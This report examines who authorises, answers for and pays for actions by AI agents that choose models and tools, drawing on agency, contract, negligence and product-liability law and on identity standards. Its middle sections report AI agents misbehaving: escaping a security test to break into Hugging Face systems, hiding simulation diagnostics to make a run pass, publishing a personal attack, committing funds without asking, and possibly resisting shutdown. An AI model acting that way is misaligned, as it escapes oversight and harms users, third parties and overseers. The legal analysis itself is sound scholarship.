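# Accountability for AI agents that choose models and take actions: authorisation and liability

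## The parties, the AI agent, and what accountability means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan several steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, buy goods and operate equipment, often without a person approving each step. Accountability for AI agents concerns who permitted an agent's act, who has to explain it, who pays for the damage and whom a regulator can punish. Courts and regulators mostly answer these questions with older law on contracts, negligence, defective products and representatives. Much of that law developed on the assumption that a human chose the act.

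In an invented example, a company that runs a refrigerated warehouse uses an agent to manage its energy. On a Friday, a manager tells the agent to cut the weekend's electricity bill without letting any stock spoil. The agent has an orchestrator, a component (usually a language model) that chooses which models and tools to call and in what order. The orchestrator picks one model to forecast power prices and another to estimate how fast the pallets warm up once the compressors stop. The second model is an old version whose estimates suit frozen goods better than chilled ones. The orchestrator combines the two results, selects six hours without cooling on Saturday night as the cheapest plan, and switches the compressors off. By Sunday, a consignment of chilled salmon belonging to a small importer is unfit to sell.

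The manager set the goal and went home. Months earlier, the warehouse company had given the agent control of the compressors. The firm that built the agent had decided which models the orchestrator could choose from and had not required it to ask anyone before turning off the cooling. Two other companies had trained the models. Nobody chose the six hours, and nobody knew that night that an old model was supplying the estimate. The loss depended on choices by all these people and companies, but the choice that spoiled the fish arose during the run, the single execution of the task from the instruction to the last action.

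### What makes software an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the most useful one for liability. IMDA had convened a working group of more than twenty people from legal practice, universities, government and industry. The paper's definition focuses on three features because each causes problems when something goes wrong.

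The first is autonomy, which is how far the system operates without human intervention between instruction and outcome. It matters whether the system can define its own steps, and whether people approve those steps or see only the result. The less people intervene, the harder it is to connect an outcome to any one of them. Planning and decision-making is the capacity to break a goal into sub-tasks, choose among courses of action and adapt when an attempt fails. The risk is that the system may competently carry out a wrong plan. Action-taking is the ability to change things, digital or physical, usually through tools. If a chatbot had only recommended switching off the compressors, a person would have had to act on that advice before it could affect the fish.

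All three come in degrees, and many commercial systems combine a language model's planning with fixed rules about what it may access or change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Only the human user has goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, while the agent has solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. In the cold-store run, the manager kept control of the goal, and the damage came from the means. Somebody had granted the agent the freedom to choose those means. Some members of the Singapore group pointed out that how much autonomy an agent has can itself be a design choice, such as giving it a tool for navigating the web.

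### Seven roles

IMDA sorts the people and companies around an agent into seven roles. The table fits them to the cold store.

| Role | In the cold-store run | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model for estimating how fast pallets warm | Training data, safety testing, stated limits on use |
| Tooling provider | The maker of the software link to the compressors | How the tool works and who can call it |
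| Platform provider | The cloud service that offers a kit for building agents | Terms of use, and which models and applications it hosts |
| System provider | The firm that built the energy agent and sells it to warehouses | Orchestration, choice of tools, features for human approval |
| Deployer | The warehouse company | The agent's permissions, its tasks, the oversight of it |
| User | The manager | The instruction, and any approval the agent requests |
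| Third party | The salmon importer | Very little beyond challenging the result or seeking a remedy |

The importer counts as a third party because it had no part in building or running the agent, even though it has a storage contract with the warehouse.

These roles are archetypes, and one company can hold several. A model developer that sells an assistant directly to the public is also a system provider, and so is a deployer that builds its agent in-house. The working group's longer list also separates the company that supplies an orchestration framework from whoever configures and runs it day to day. The list includes faulty routing logic that selects the wrong model or tool among the framework supplier's possible errors. This distinction matters in the cold store case because the old model might have been selected through bad routing logic or through a setting that somebody at the warehouse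 had left unchanged.

This report follows the EU's AI Act in calling the organisation that uses an AI system the "deployer". Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user" and keep "deployer" for the intermediary that adapts a model to a particular purpose.

Knowledge is also divided among the parties in the chain. Reed and colleagues note that developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but may know nothing of those limits. In the example, the developer could have known that its estimates were poor for chilled goods, and the warehouse knew that it had such goods.

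### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for the salmon?" can mean four different things, and the answers need not name the same company.

*Authorisation* is permission for an act, given by someone entitled to give it. It has a legal form and a technical one, and either can easily exist without the other. The agent had working credentials for the compressors, so it had technical access. The credentials cannot establish whether the manager had the authority to put a customer's fish at risk, or whether "cut the bill" conveyed any such permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the protocols through which agents now identify themselves to other systems. Those protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority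 under which it acted.

*Accountability* is the obligation to explain what happened and put it right. The warehouse company has to find out why the cooling stopped, tell the importer, and change the set-up. It would have to do most of this even if no fish had been lost.

*Liability* is the obligation to compensate. It can arise even when every action was authorised. If the storage contract promised a temperature below two degrees, the warehouse may have to pay for breaking that promise, however careful it was.

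*Regulatory duty* is owed to the state, and a regulator can impose a fine whether or not anyone sues. A food-safety authority might act against the warehouse even if the importer had thrown the salmon away and nobody had eaten any. Some regulatory duties require a particular outcome, while others require only reasonable care. Reed and colleagues give the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example of the first kind. It makes the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data responsible for processing it lawfully and for demonstrating compliance. The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation that deploys a decision-making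 system and uses its output also takes on the regulatory responsibility.

However, duties of this kind are less strict in practice than on paper. Regulators publish guidance and tend to be more lenient with those who follow it, and governance can reduce risk but cannot eliminate it. Reed and colleagues conclude that the standard applied in practice is closer to due diligence, which requires more than reasonable care but falls some way short of a guarantee.

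### Four bodies of law

Contract law enforces the terms the parties agreed to. A claimant has to show a binding agreement, a breach, and a resulting loss of a kind that both sides could reasonably have contemplated. Under the doctrine of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe obligations under it. The importer can therefore enforce its storage contract against the warehouse, but ordinarily can't enforce the warehouse's contract with the system provider.

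A claimant can sue in negligence without having a contract with the defendant, but must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard of care, and so caused damage of a foreseeable kind. The importer would have to say what a careful warehouse company, or a careful builder of agents, would have done differently.

Product liability is strict, so a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to IMDA, Singapore's product liability rules apply only in narrow contexts and do not cover losses from AI, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

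Under agency law, a principal authorises another person, the agent in law, to deal with third parties, and the agent's acts within that authority bind the principal. Authority can be actual, whether express or implied from the circumstances. It can also be ostensible, when the principal's own words or conduct lead the third party to reasonably believe that the agent has it. A related doctrine, vicarious liability, makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. Both parties to an agency relationship must be legal persons, which an AI agent is not, so applying these rules to software requires an analogy or a change in the law. The Singapore group explored the idea briefly before giving priority to contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence.

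### Nobody can sue the agent

A legal person is anyone or anything, including a company, that can hold rights, owe duties and appear as a party in court. Blycha and colleagues report that no AI system has yet gained that status anywhere. The nearest exception they find is the decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs partly on code and can register as a legal entity in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands. This recognition applies to the organisation, not to any software inside it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) write in *Operational Agency* that AI is currently property, bears no duties, and so incurs no direct liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior English lawyers, took the same view in a legal statement of July 2026. The statement, summarised in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), does not bind any court.

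Some American states have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Idaho was the first, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), with a 2022 law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 act forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills of this general type in twelve states and enactments in four, and says that one of the sponsors' motives is to keep humans accountable for harm.

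Defendants have nevertheless tried to blame the AI itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own misleading statements to a customer. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. California has barred a related argument. Since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section does not itself make anyone liable. It also preserves other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, so a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of damage.

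So a claimant always has to find a person or company to claim against, but may not find one that has to pay. If every company in the cold-store chain took reasonable care, a claim in negligence fails and the importer has to look to its contract.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) starts from a different weakness, which is that people cannot perfectly monitor their agents. Making the human principal pay deters nothing where preventing the harm would have been impracticable. The article proposes housing agents in limited-liability companies, "A-corps", which a claimant could sue. The deterrence argument is sound, but liability is also meant to compensate, and limited liability would cap the importer's recovery at whatever the A-corp owned unless a court held its owners liable. The article accepts that lawmakers might have to make that easier, or even make the owners' liability unlimited.

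### Why sanctions miss the agent

Employers can tolerate delegating to subordinates they cannot watch all day partly because the subordinates have something to lose. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe American agency law as a way to turn self-interest into loyalty, because human agents who do not comply risk their income, reputation, assets and freedom. An AI agent has none of these, and a judgment against it, even if the law allowed one, would give it no reason to behave differently.

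DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. Writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, he imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong, but either change would hide evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist might take the same shortcut, but would decide knowing that it could harm them later. When an agent takes it, people respond afterwards by investigating, retraining the model or cutting its permissions. Those people and their institution bear the consequences, while the component that selected the action has no stake in them. DeBardeleben does not measure how strongly the fear of consequences restrains people, and he concedes that the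 pressure is often weak, but he argues that it acts on the human decision-maker before the act.

DeBardeleben applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026, when an agent in an internal OpenAI security evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each action, but OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its refusals of such requests, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. In November, California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged attacks, basing its case on the company's own conduct. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accused OpenAI of developing and testing highly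 capable models without adequate safeguards.

The law holds the manufacturer and the operator responsible for an autopilot or a medical device, and nobody disciplines the device itself. One could argue that the same approach is enough for AI agents. DeBardeleben accepts much of this argument and does not want to shift blame from the deployer to the software. But he argues that although liability gives a company a reason to be careful, it can affect a particular action only through what the company has built in beforehand. He also does not think engineers should try to give agents something to lose. Most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and one that did might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority.

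For the warehouse, then, the prospect of paying for spoiled salmon has to lead to a control that works on a Saturday night when nobody is in the building, such as a temperature limit that the agent cannot override or a rule that it must reach a person before stopping the cooling.

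## How an AI agent chooses models and combines their results

An AI agent decides part of the order of its steps while it runs, whereas in conventional software a programmer writes that order in advance. As a result, the agent makes some of the choices that matter for liability when nobody is watching.

A language model takes in text and returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as one that switches off a compressor. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The program sends the model the task, a list of tools and a description of the current situation, and the model replies with a recommendation. The program then calls the tool, adds the result to the description and sends everything back, because the model keeps no memory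 of earlier calls. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

The table follows the invented cold-store run through the loop, with a few details added.

| Step | What people had fixed beforehand | What the run decided |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The warehouse company let the manager give the agent tasks | Nothing yet: the manager chose the goal, a lower bill and no spoiled stock |
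| Breakdown into subtasks | The system provider wrote the orchestrator's standing instructions | To forecast prices and estimate warming, but not to look up which goods were in store |
| Choice of model | The system provider drew up the list of models | Which model got which subtask |
| Call | The model developer set the form of the inputs | The figures to send, such as pallet weights and outside temperature |
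| Acceptance or rejection | The system provider wrote a rule that accepted any number in the right format | To accept the warming estimate |
| Merging | The system provider told the orchestrator to prefer the cheapest safe plan | That six hours without cooling was that plan |
| Action | The warehouse company granted control of the compressors, and the system provider required no approval | To switch them off on Saturday night |

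People decided everything in the middle column without knowing about the salmon. They could not have listed the choices in the right-hand column in advance, because each one depended on the results before it.

### Routers, catalogues and delegation

The "choice of model" row covers varied cases, and how much a deployer can know about the choice depends on the product.

A router is a model that picks another model to answer a prompt. The deployer sends every prompt to a single model name, and the router forwards it. In November 2026, Microsoft's *model-router* on Azure had 43 models to choose from, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. According to Microsoft, the default mode considers the models whose quality for that prompt is within, for example, 1% to 2% of the best model's, and picks the cheapest. A cost-saving mode widens the band to 5% or 6%, and a quality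 mode ignores price. The router bases its choice on text alone even when the prompt includes an image, so a photograph of half-thawed pallets would not influence which model had to interpret it.

A deployer can set the mode and restrict the router to chosen models, and the router then won't use new models until someone adds them. Under the default settings, the router can choose any model Microsoft puts on its list. The current version, dated 18 November 2025, launched with 18 models and had 28 by June 2026 and 43 by November, all under the same version label. The list also still includes old models, such as a GPT-4o version from November 2024. If one model fails to respond, the router sends the prompt to the next most suitable one. The reply names the model that produced it, and Microsoft advises customers to log that name and to bypass the router for work that needs the same model every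 time.

An orchestrator with a catalogue of models picks a named model for each subtask. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a product that does this, called Computer, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it divided work among 19 models, using Claude Opus 4.6 for orchestration and coding, Google's Gemini for deep research and xAI's Grok for quick, light tasks. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told the magazine, "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." A claimant might find that remark useful because it presents model selection as part of what Perplexity sells. According to VentureBeat, users can also assign subtasks to particular models, in which case they make part of the choice.

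The models available to an agent can change quickly. The agent offered by fal, a company that hosts image and video models, works from a list that refreshes every few minutes. If a user pins a model, the agent will not substitute another. Otherwise it follows fal's current recommendations, which change as new models launch, so the same request could go to different models on the same day even if the user has not changed any settings. When a call fails, the agent diagnoses the problem, adjusts the input (by shrinking an oversized reference image, for example) and tries again, up to three times before it asks the user what to do.

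An orchestrator can also delegate a subtask to another company's agent, which then makes its own choices. Many such handovers use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in 2025. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller gets a task number, status updates and a "card" describing the agent's skills, but not the agent's model, tools, memory or plan. A routing agent reads the card's list of skills when it decides where to send work. Ghumare compares part of that list to product copy, so the selection can rest on the supplier's own advertising.

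Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can delegate tasks to outside agents. Leena AI's *Setup Leena MCP & A2A in Microsoft Copilot Studio* shows customers how to connect the company's workplace assistant for this purpose. A person makes the connection. Copilot Studio's orchestrator then decides whether to send a given question to the outside agent and presents the answer in its own chat, as Microsoft describes in a demonstration with a botanical agent.

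Companies control which agents are available to their users. Google Cloud says administrators of Gemini Enterprise must add an outside agent from the marketplace before users can reach it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), made a registry of agents and tools generally available in August, and a curator decides which submitted records to approve. But this approval does not determine which agent is selected later. Caylent, an AWS partner, describes a customer project in which an orchestrator used the registry during the run to discover specialised agents before contacting them.

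Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, concludes that no human chose the specific combination of agents that carried out a delegated task. This is also true, in a weaker sense, of routers and catalogues. If a run makes five calls and any of Microsoft's 43 models can take each one, there are 43⁵, or about 147 million, possible sequences, and nobody has reviewed them. The deployer can still list the 43 models, but it may have no list of the agents involved in a delegated task, because a remote agent can delegate subtasks to further agents.

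Suppose the warehouse's agent had sent the warming estimate to a refrigeration consultant's agent, which passed it to a third company's agent. The warehouse approved the consultant, and the consultant approved the third company, but nobody at any of the three approved the whole chain. Srinivasan points out that this makes several legal doctrines hard to apply, including the American rule on component parts, which assumes that somebody selected the parts. The warehouse could avoid the problem by permitting a single outside agent and forbidding it by contract to delegate further, though it would lose some flexibility.

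### Errors that no single model made

A run can go wrong even when each model in it works as its developer described. In the cold store, the price model forecast prices well and the orchestrator compared the plans correctly. The error arose because a plan for chilled fish used a warming estimate that assumed frozen pallets.

Uncertainty gets lost in the same handovers. Suppose the warming model had been right about chilled goods and estimated that they stay safe for six hours, plus or minus two. If the orchestrator passes on only the "six", a plan to stop the cooling for six hours has roughly an even chance of spoiling the stock, and later steps lack the information to detect that risk.

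*Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025), a review of possible uses in hospitals, gives a hypothetical example. A radiologist reports a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule" in a lung, which calls for another scan in three to six months. One agent shortens this to "ground-glass nodule", and the recommended interval becomes six to twelve months. A second agent writes "pulmonary opacity", from which no clear recommendation follows. Neither rewording is plainly false, but together they lose the detail that made the follow-up urgent. The review also lists an agent that misreads the output of a failed scanning tool as "no nodules".

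These examples are illustrations, since agents had not entered radiology practice when the review appeared. However, the review also cites an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues optimised the individual components of a multi-agent system and the system performed worse overall, because information passed less well between the components. A supplier in such a system could prove that it had improved its own component and still have helped to cause the failure.

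### Thirty-four models and one report

An agent can ask several models and trust the answer most of them give. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when different models work from the same evidence.

Thirty-four models, ranging from very small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 169 multiple-choice radiology questions twice, once from the question alone and once with a report attached. A fixed pipeline produced each report by picking out the key concepts in the question, searching Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and having one orchestrator model summarise the results. All 34 models received the same report for each question. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, H = −Σ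 p log p, where p is the share of models choosing each option. Entropy is zero when every model agrees and rises as the answers spread out.

| Measure | Question alone | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that answered correctly | 74% | 81% |
| Median entropy | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Median share choosing the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was wrong | 16 | 20 |
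| Questions on which at least 80% agreed but under 40% were right | 1 | 3 |

On balance the report helped, and weaker models gained most. Ministral-8B, a small model, improved from 54% to 76%, while many of the stronger models hardly changed. But agreement among the models increased more than their accuracy did. On the question with the largest drop, the share of models that answered correctly fell by 79 percentage points, a net loss of 27 of the 34 models.

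The rise from 16 wrong majorities to 20 is small and could be due to chance. The level of agreement also still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the report, the median majority was 97% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. A system that flagged narrow majorities would have caught many of the errors, but not the three on which nearly all the models agreed.

Even without any report, the majority was wrong on 16 of the 169 questions. If the 34 models had each been right 74% of the time and erred independently, a wrong answer should have received the most votes on fewer than one question. The models evidently found the same questions hard even before they received common evidence.

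The study covers only one part of a run. The models answered from text alone, without exchanging any information, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. As a partial remedy, Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest varying the retrieved evidence so that one misleading source does not reach every model.

### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose a run has 20 steps, each 98% reliable, and succeeds only if all of them do. If failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

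0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one run in three then contains a failure, even though each step fails only one time in fifty. This figure does not predict how often any real agent would fail. Bluethgen and colleagues note that an agent can reach a good result through imperfect steps, so some failures do no harm. A check that caught errors before the next step would also raise the success rate.

Multiplying the reliabilities of the steps gives the reliability of the whole run only if the steps fail independently. When steps share a cause of failure, they tend to fail in the same runs, so the run can be more reliable than the product of its steps. For example, if 20 steps are each 98% reliable and always fail together, 98% of runs succeed. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, each step spoils a different 2% of runs, and only 60% succeed. A court or an insurer that knows only that each step is 98%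 reliable therefore has a wide range to work with, from 60% to 98%, for the reliability of the run.

Second opinions are less useful when models make the same errors. Suppose three models answer the same question and each is wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about 0.12% of cases, or one in 850. If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 2% of cases, and the two extra models make the answer look confirmed without making it more accurate. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and a deployer can't tell where from each model's individual accuracy.

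### Is the agent responsible for what it accepts?

Many of these errors enter when the agent accepts a result, so one might place responsibility at that step. Burgess argues for this from promise theory, which he first developed to model software that manages computers without central control. Its premise is that an independent part of a system can promise only its own behaviour. A tool can offer a result but cannot make the agent use it, so the recipient makes the decisive choice. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.

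Burgess assigns responsibility at each handover in a run. The language model is responsible for accepting and answering the prompt. The agent, by which Burgess means the program around the model, is responsible for acting on the answer, even if the answer is inappropriate. A tool is responsible for allowing the agent's request, and the agent is then responsible for accepting or rejecting the tool's result, even if the result is false. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user is responsible for using the whole chain.

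This is a good way to find where somebody could have stopped a bad result. It can't settle who is liable, because being able to refuse something doesn't by itself make a person liable for accepting it. In negligence, the question would be whether a careful company would have built an agent that rejected the estimate, and a bare "six hours" from an opaque remote agent may give no sign of trouble. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even to a buyer who freely accepted it.

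The principle also sets no limit on how far downstream responsibility can pass. The warehouse is downstream of its agent, and the importer, who chose the warehouse, is downstream of both. Applied strictly, the principle would leave the importer with the loss. Burgess avoids that result by making the agent responsible for cleaning up harm to third parties, which is sensible but is an additional rule. He also needs a separate argument for moving responsibility from the agent to its owner, because if no one can promise on another's behalf, the owner cannot promise on the agent's. Burgess also relies on terms and conditions under which users accept tools at their own risk. Such terms may bind the warehouse, but the importer never agreed to them.

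Burgess suggests that where tracing becomes impractical, responsibility could extend to the AI agent itself, which society might treat first as an artefact, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. Under current law, however, the importer could not sue the agent.

He concedes much of this. He treats legal authority as a convention, expects that most cases will probably end in a compromise among several parties, and leaves each society to decide for itself how to do justice. He also accepts that a negligent policy for accepting results could shift the blame, which could help a claimant. In the cold store, the agent accepted the warming estimate because it was a number in the right format. Somebody at the system provider wrote that rule, and the importer's lawyers can ask why it did not also require the estimate to state which goods it covered.

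## What a user's instruction authorises

Suppose a warehouse manager tells an AI agent to cut the weekend's electricity bill without letting any stock spoil, and does not mention the compressors. Does that instruction authorise the agent to switch them off for six hours? Agency law has long dealt with the same question about human representatives, under the heading of actual authority. Its rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, but they are the most developed account of how to interpret a short instruction.

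### Reading an instruction

Actual authority comes from what the principal says or does in dealing with the legal agent. It is express when the principal's words name the act, and implied when the act is a normal part of the job. An owner who asks someone to run a shop has impliedly allowed them to order stock and pay the window cleaner, but almost certainly not to sell the building.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes the American rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and that courts often follow. An agent in the legal sense may do what the instruction names and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If the instruction is unclear, the agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes must ask. Courts judge that inference as of when the agent acted,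 so an act can be authorised even if it turns out badly.

Authority can come from past dealings as well as from words. In *Mill Street Church of Christ v Hogan*, a Kentucky case from 1990, a church hired Bill Hogan to paint its building, and he took on his brother Sam as a helper. Sam fell from a ladder and broke his arm. Nobody at the church had told Bill to hire Sam, but the job needed a second person and the church had let Bill hire his brother before. The court found that Bill had implied authority to hire Sam, which entitled Sam to workers' compensation.

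Instructions to AI agents usually name a goal but not the means, so most of the agent's authority has to be implied. An action can serve the goal and still be unauthorised. For example, an agent told to lower a warehouse's energy bill could do so by selling the compressors, but the instruction would not authorise the sale.

Switching off the compressors is a closer case. The manager ruled out spoiled stock but not interrupted cooling, and pausing compressors when power is expensive is a normal way to save money. A human night supervisor who reasonably believed that the fish would not spoil would have had actual authority to do it, even though the fish did spoil. The importer's better complaint is therefore that someone relied on a bad estimate, not that the agent disobeyed. This reasoning depends on what the supervisor believed, and Kolt notes that determining what an AI agent "believes"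 is difficult and controversial. A court could avoid this difficulty by asking what a reasonable person with the same information would have concluded.

### The Davos sponsorship

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the report as a test case.

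The instruction arguably covered the sponsorship. Heyneman wanted access to Davos, and sponsorship is a common way to buy access to a business event, so the deal could count as incidental to his objective. As far as the report shows, he set no budget. He also left the agent to deal with strangers overnight, which suggests he expected it to settle some things without him. Yao accepts that the ordinary language of scope can support either conclusion here.

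However, Heyneman asked for a slot or meetings, and a sponsorship is a purchase. A human assistant with the same instruction would have asked before promising $31,000, especially when the boss would be awake in a few hours. The case for asking is strongest when the commitment is large and asking takes little effort. Yao concludes that a general request to arrange access should not authorise a five-figure commitment.

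I think that is the better reading, 

because silence about money more naturally means that the user was not thinking of spending any. It would be closer if the fee had been 200 francs, or if Heyneman had bought sponsorships through the agent before. Even without actual authority, the organisers might have had a claim through apparent authority or ratification, which depend on how things looked to them and on what Heyneman did afterwards.

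Yao reasons that the user controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how". He compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's negligent methods. Responsibility would then shift towards the developer or deployer that let the agent negotiate without spending caps or limits on its authority, though a user who knowingly gave it blanket power to make contracts could share the fault. The comparison works for accidents but less well for the Davos case, because independent contractors such as brokers can bind their clients to contracts if authorised to. The contractor rule therefore does not settle whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs.

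Yao also distinguishes taking an unauthorised route to the user's goal from changing the goal. The sponsorship was a route to the goal, since a chain of steps connected it to Davos. A software maintainer reported a different kind of failure in February 2026. An operator had given a coding agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes to other people's projects and blog about its work. After a project rejected its code, the agent wrote and published a personalised attack. The instruction allowed blogging, but the attack did nothing to fix bugs, and Yao treats writing it as a drift away from the operator's goal.

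### How computer systems check permission

A website or mail server checks data that somebody set up in advance and cannot determine what Heyneman would reasonably have wanted. The table shows the steps for an invented user who wants the same thing from Davos as Heyneman did but prepares more carefully.

| Step | What the user sets up | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An identifier for the agent, separate from the user's own | Which agent is calling |
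| Credential | A secret key with which the agent signs its requests | That the caller really is that agent |
| Scope | Permission to read and send email and use the calendar | Which operations the service will carry out |
| Spending limit | A payment card capped at 500 francs | The most the agent can pay with that card |
| Expiry | An end date of Sunday midnight, with a way to revoke sooner | When the permission stops |
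| Delegation token | A signed statement naming both user and agent | That this user gave this agent these permissions |

Many agents skip the first and last steps. Software usually gets limited access to an account through OAuth 2.0, the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person who consents at the time and a single handover, from one app to one service. Developers who apply it unchanged to agents tend either to let the agent reuse the user's own token, so that the service cannot tell the agent's acts from the user's, or to give it a broad, permanent key, which lets it do far more than the task needs.

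*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) instead recommends a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with three linked tokens. The first is the ordinary identity token that a login provider issues for the user, and the second describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two, for example through a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The delegation token should also state when it expires or where a service can check whether it has been revoked. A service that receives a request confirms that both identity tokens are valid and that the delegation token refers to them, then checks what the user permitted.

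All of this could work as intended and still let the sponsorship through. Suppose the invented user's agent emails the organisers to accept a package at 24,000 francs. The mail service finds a valid user, a valid agent, an unexpired token and permission to send email, so it sends the message. The 500-franc cap doesn't prevent this, because the agent has only promised to pay and has not used a card. The user could have withheld permission to send email, but then the agent could not have asked for meetings either.

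The scope permits an operation, such as sending a message, but the user's intention was about what the message would commit them to. The same gap exists with human representatives. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that fiduciaries are able to use a power for more purposes than they are allowed to.

Signed payment mandates come closer to recording what the user authorised. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" that lists the exact goods and price. A user who will be away can sign an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as the kind of goods, a maximum price and an expiry date. A cart mandate comes close to express authority for a single purchase. An intent mandate lets the agent choose within the conditions, so disputes about implied authority can still arise. Neither mandate would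 have stopped the email, because the organisers could have accepted a promise without asking for a mandate.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked for comments on a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also described the demonstration project as "planned".

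The centre has since released a summary of the comments, and it invites feedback on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses on its website in place of AI.) Two blog posts by NIST staff followed, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it, and warns that shared credentials create gaps in accountability. None of these documents is a finished design that a company could adopt.

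Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, would require consumer agents to have documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user. It would also direct NIST to identify technical standards for dealings between agents and online platforms. A documented authorisation would make disputes like Heyneman's easier to decide, though it could be as vague as his request.

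### When one agent engages another

Under agency law, an agent must by default do the job personally. Kolt gives two exceptions. An agent may appoint a sub-agent if something the principal said or did gives reasonable grounds to believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency, when it is not feasible to reach the principal and someone has to act to protect the principal's interests. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

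Suppose again that the warehouse's agent sends the warming estimate to a refrigeration consultant's agent, which passes it to a third company's agent. The warehouse connected the consultant's agent itself, so it plainly consented to the first step. Whether it consented to the second depends on its contract with the consultant or, if the contract doesn't cover this, on whether consultants in that trade normally subcontract such work. The emergency exception would not apply, because a forecast for a planned saving can wait. It might apply if a compressor failed at night and the agent called in a repair firm after the manager did not answer.

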